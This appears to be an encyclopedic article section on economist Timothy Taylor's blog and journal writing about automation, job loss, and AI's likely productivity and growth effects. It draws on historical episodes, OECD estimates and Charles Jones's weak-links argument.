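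Four numbered points from Dicandia follow, most of them with a figure:

- Manufacturing workers are much more likely than before to have a college degree.
- College-educated workers earn somewhat more in manufacturing than similar workers do elsewhere, but workers without college don't.
- Manufacturing productivity, which once grew faster than in the rest of the economy, has fallen slightly since 2007.
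- The workforce shrank as a share of the total mainly because fewer young people entered, and manufacturers now complain that they can't find enough workers.

Taylor makes his only openly personal remark in parentheses after the last point, where he says "the economist in me" suggests that higher wage premiums would attract more workers. Dicandia's second finding supports him, since workers without college currently earn no more by choosing factory work. The post ends with two paragraphs quoted from Dicandia.

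Taylor also recommends reading in JEP itself. The American Economic Association's *JEP Recommendations for Further Reading* describes his regular column there, which appeared in the Fall 2026 issue. The column is mainly for people who teach economics. He selects articles that may help them teach undergraduates, along with some of broader cultural interest. The articles mostly explain or bring together existing work and contain little original research. The page also refers readers to his blog, which is open to anyone curious about economics. Taylor uses the column and the blog to share what he finds in his reading, and he asks readers of both to send him articles.

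## Artificial intelligence in his writing

Taylor came to artificial intelligence through an older subject, the fear that machines will leave people without work. He was posting about that fear by December 2014, almost exactly eight years before ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) familiar to the public. He usually found an old warning and compared it with what had happened since.

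### Old alarms about automation

Taylor's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) is about the early 1960s. American unemployment had risen from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, and *Time* ran a story on "The Automation Jobless". President Kennedy asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers in the same speech where he proposed going to the moon. President Johnson later signed a law creating a national commission on technology and jobs. By the time the commission reported in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent.

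The commission concluded that the number of people out of work depended mostly on total demand for goods and services. Technology had more influence on which people lost their jobs, and where. A factory that automates may lay off its welders, but if customers across the economy are spending more, other employers will be hiring. The commission summarized this as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Taylor guessed that many economists could still accept most of this fifty years later, though he noted that they disagreed about whether the slogan would stay true. He also thought a modern economist would worry at least as much about inequality as about unemployment.

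Taylor sometimes brings up the commission when he meets people who think technology is about to wipe out jobs. They usually dismiss it because today's technology is so different. He answers that new technologies always differ from old ones, and that what matters is how an economy and its workers get through the change. He conceded that the present might be unlike anything before it, since nobody can prove or disprove this, but he was "highly wary" of the claim.

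In a March 2016 Conversable Economist post, *Automation and Job Loss*, Taylor discussed a 1927 speech by James J. Davis, the US labor secretary and a former ironworker. Davis described a bottle-making machine that let one worker do what 41 had done by hand, and asked what the country was doing for the men it displaced. Unemployment in 1927 was 3.9 percent. Taylor closed with what he called his "obligatory reminder" that current fears aren't necessarily overblown just because past ones were.

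Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, was a more formidable opponent. He argued in *Scientific American* in 1982 that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, while computers were taking over the work of the nervous system, so past experience was no longer a reliable guide. People now say much the same about AI. In another Conversable Economist post, *Automation and Job Loss* (August 2016), Taylor checked Leontief's essay against the three decades that followed it.

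Leontief had worried that unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next. The rate was above 10 percent when his essay appeared, but it had since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower in several periods. Leontief had also looked to a shorter working week to spread the remaining work. Taylor thought this overlooked new products. People could work far fewer hours if they were content with the medical care and computers of 1982, but he saw few Americans who would be.

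Leontief's happiest example was an Iowa farm family who had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses. Fifty years later, machines did most of their work, and the family's income from the machines more than made up for any fall in their income from labor. Taylor pointed out that most of their neighbors had left farming, as agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25 or 30 percent to 2 or 3 percent over those fifty years. He was therefore not sure that computers were more disruptive than tractors had been.

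Taylor thought Leontief had been right about inequality. Incomes had become steadily more unequal since 1982, and low-skilled workers had fewer opportunities. Taylor normally keeps his politics off the blog, but he was fairly direct about what to do. He agreed with Leontief that governments should not obstruct new technology, even indirectly. But he distrusted Leontief's proposal that government, management and labor plan the adjustment together, because existing firms and their workers are the ones a new technology is most likely to disrupt. He preferred to address inequality itself through taxes on higher incomes, wage subsidies for low-paid workers, and public spending on schools, retraining, transport, parks and the like.

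He still expected the change to be painful. In the Conversable Economist post *Worries about Automation and Manufacturing Job Loss from 1940* (2020), he discussed a 1940 *New York Times* article on whether machines displace workers in the long run. One of its examples was the cigar industry, which had 112,000 wage earners in 1921. By 1935, one type of machine had displaced an estimated 44,000 hand workers and created 17,000 new jobs, mostly for unskilled workers. Taylor wrote that "no plausible safety net will eliminate the trauma" of such changes, although they also bring higher wages and new products.

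Together, the posts are a good argument against predicting mass unemployment just because a machine is impressive, but they have two weaknesses. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can understate the damage. More seriously, in every episode Taylor describes, displaced workers or their children found something to do that machines couldn't yet do. Leontief worried that people might end up like farm horses, which had no other work once tractors replaced them. Taylor replied that Leontief had overstated his case, and the employment figures for 1982 to 2016 support him, but they don't show what would happen with machines that nobody had built yet.

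### The journal's articles on automation

Taylor edited several well-known JEP articles on automation in the same years, though the views are their authors' own. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) argued that journalists and even experts overstate how far machines replace people. He argued that automation also complements labor, because when a machine takes over part of a job, the worker's remaining part can become more valuable, which raises productivity, earnings and the demand for workers.

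Near the beginning, Autor quotes the 1961 *Time* story that Taylor had posted about the previous December. Autor had edited JEP until 2014 and Taylor was handling the text, so either could have shown it to the other. In the same issue, *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth 2015) traces such worries up to the time it was written. One of its recent examples is a lecture by Lawrence Summers, who had been among JEP's first associate editors. Taylor recommended this article in the Leontief post.

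Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) gave a less comforting account in *Automation and New Tasks*. When machines take over tasks from workers, the "displacement effect" reduces labor's share of value added, the income that production generates. A workshop that mechanizes and doubles its value added without raising its wage bill halves labor's share, even if it dismisses nobody. New tasks for people can raise that share, as the title implies. This fits what Taylor took from Leontief, that the number of jobs can hold up while a growing share of the gains goes to people other than workers.

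### The productivity estimates of July 2025

On July 7, 2025, Taylor posted *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity?* on Conversable Economist. Searches found no earlier post by him on generative AI, but this is unlikely to be his first, because ChatGPT had by then been out for more than two and a half years.

Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it, and productivity growth is its annual percentage increase. Labor productivity, usually output per hour worked, is the most common measure, according to a primer from RAND, an American research organization. The economist Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, describes productivity growth as essentially the speed limit on rising living standards. The estimates Taylor reported are for total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital combined. A firm that gets more output from each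 worker only because it bought more machines may have raised its labor productivity but not its total factor productivity.

Taylor took the estimates from five OECD economists, Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal, Katharina Laengle, Matthias Schief and Filiz Unsal. They calculated that AI could add between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth over the next decade, which would leave productivity about 3 to 7 percent higher than it would otherwise be. They expected smaller gains in the other countries they studied, and the smallest in Japan. For comparison, they cited estimates that computers and the internet had contributed up to 1 to 1.5 points a year in the decade from the mid-1990s. Taylor described the AI forecast as mid-range among published forecasts.

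These numbers look small next to the gains in studies of particular tasks that Taylor also presented, in which AI tools improved customer service by 14 percent and coding by 56 percent. The difference arises because AI helps with only some tasks, and only some firms use it. A rough estimate for the whole economy is the share of tasks that AI can help with, times the share of firms that adopt it, times the saving on each task.

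Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI can help with 40 percent of tasks, that 40 percent of firms are using it by the end of the decade, and that it saves them 30 percent of the cost of each task. The gain is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 4.8 percent over ten years, which is a little under half a percentage point a year. If only 20 percent of firms adopt it, the gain falls to about a quarter of a point. If 60 percent do, it rises to 0.7. (These inputs are invented, and the OECD economists' calculation is more elaborate.)

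Taylor listed several things that could make the estimates too high or too low, starting with adoption. He also asked whether firms would need to spend time and money on new skills and equipment before they benefited from AI, whether it would speed up research, and whether competition among suppliers would keep it cheap. The OECD economists were also cautious because industries with fast productivity growth have tended to shrink as a share of the economy, as their prices fall and they need fewer workers. The industries that AI improves most may therefore count for less in the economy-wide total.

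Taylor began the post by saying that friends and relatives had told him AI was already useful in their work, often for first drafts of a slide, an internship recommendation or some computer code. It seemed to him that the tools saved considerable time early on but, at least for tasks like these, "almost never get you close to a final version" of the quality people wanted.

This was secondhand evidence from a few people about the tools of mid-2025. It is now out of date, most obviously for programming, where AI systems often deliver finished work. The change also affects the estimates, because a tool that only produces a draft leaves a person to do the rest, which limits the saving on each task. If the saving in the example above doubled from 30 to 60 percent and nothing else changed, the gain would rise to about 0.9 points a year, more than the top of the OECD range.

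Economists had also begun to look for AI's effects in the national statistics. Imas (2026) first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual tasks were not yet visible in the aggregate data. In March 2026 he reported that a large upward revision to those data seemed to show signs of these gains, though he did not consider this conclusive.

### Growth and health in 2026

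By 2026 AI was one of Taylor's regular subjects. The site index of Conversable Economist (2026) lists 47 new posts from January 12 to April 17, seven of them with AI in the title. He posted an interview with Autor about AI and jobs, and also wrote about competition with China, productivity and whether AI tools can be "pro-worker". He evidently still had doubts about relying on what the tools produce, since he called one post in March "StatGPT: The Dangers of Asking AI about Statistics" and another "The Flaws of Overconfident AI".

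In August, Taylor announced a JEP issue that opened with a symposium on AI (*Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, 2026). Four days later, he discussed its first article, by Charles Jones, in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He told readers that he had no financial conflict of interest, since the journal and the blog are both free, but acknowledged an intellectual one, because he finds what JEP publishes interesting.

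Jones starts from the fact that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, the internal combustion engine and the internet all arrived in that time, but none seems to have changed the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion. Taylor asked his readers what they would have predicted in 1970 if they had known how cheap computing would become. He suspected that many would have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

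Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, an idea economists call the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Taylor compared it to a car whose top speed is limited by the parts that can't handle 300 miles an hour, even if other parts can. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so making all of it free would have a limited benefit. Taylor added that AI can't create land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may be slow to adapt.

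Taylor reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which total output would rise by only 19 percent even if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Taylor doesn't give the assumptions behind the 19 percent figure, but a standard formula reproduces it. If a share *s* of inputs becomes free and unlimited, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ, which is below 1, measures how easily plentiful inputs can stand in for scarce ones. With *s* at one half, output rises by 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and doubles if σ is 0.5.

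So the result depends heavily on how well unlimited thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else, and nobody has measured that for AI. Spread over twenty years, a 19 percent gain adds about 0.9 percentage points a year, which is again above the range Taylor reported in 2025 and would be a large addition to growth of 2 percent. His claim that the effects will look modest "for a decade or two" is therefore most persuasive for the first few years, while firms are still reorganizing and the weak links are still in place.

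Taylor was also more skeptical than Jones, whose article he was discussing, that AI would produce very large economic gains. He acknowledged that such gains would follow if machines could do everything at almost no cost, but found that outcome hard to imagine. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an earlier version of the article, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

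Taylor had asked in 2025 whether competition would make AI cheap. The other article in the symposium is relevant to that question. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis studied the market in which businesses buy the use of AI models. They found that the price of a given level of AI had fallen roughly a thousandfold, that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones, and that the leading models changed often. These conditions, at least, look good for wide adoption, although a low price does not remove the other weak links.

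Taylor ended his post on Jones with health, which he thought discussions of AI neglected. He wrote that AI is strong on well-defined problems, "think chess, or a math proof", where it can draw on a vast body of knowledge to suggest answers. It might therefore speed up research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. Someone who doubted that economic growth was worth the social disruption might feel differently about several more decades of healthy life, and such gains could matter more for human well-being than faster growth. He was more hopeful here about AI's abilities than he had been the year before. He did not return to his remark about first drafts, though AI could write poor recommendation letters and still be good at proofs.

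### Editing, safety and regulation

That remark is also the closest Taylor comes in these posts to discussing AI in his own line of work. He mentions slides, recommendations and code, but not journal articles or editing. JEP requires authors to disclose their use of AI, but that is the AEA's policy and doesn't show what he thinks. His 2012 essay says that explaining an argument can teach the author something, so he may worry that authors who have software do the explaining will learn less, though this is only an inference.

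Taylor says little about AI's dangers. Jones warns in his abstract that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the harm, because damaging one link can break a chain. A bad actor with a very capable AI might hack the financial system or a virology lab. Taylor printed the abstract in full when he announced the issue but left the warning out of his post on the article. In 2025 he had listed "malicious activities" among the things that could reduce AI's overall benefit to society, without elaborating.

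Taylor also does not say in any of these posts how governments should regulate AI, though they are a small share of the more than 3,000 on his blog. The closest he comes to stating a principle is in 2016, when he agrees with Leontief that policy should not obstruct technological progress, even indirectly. He was writing about jobs and incomes, so it would be a stretch to read that as a position on whether a company should have to test a powerful model before releasing it.
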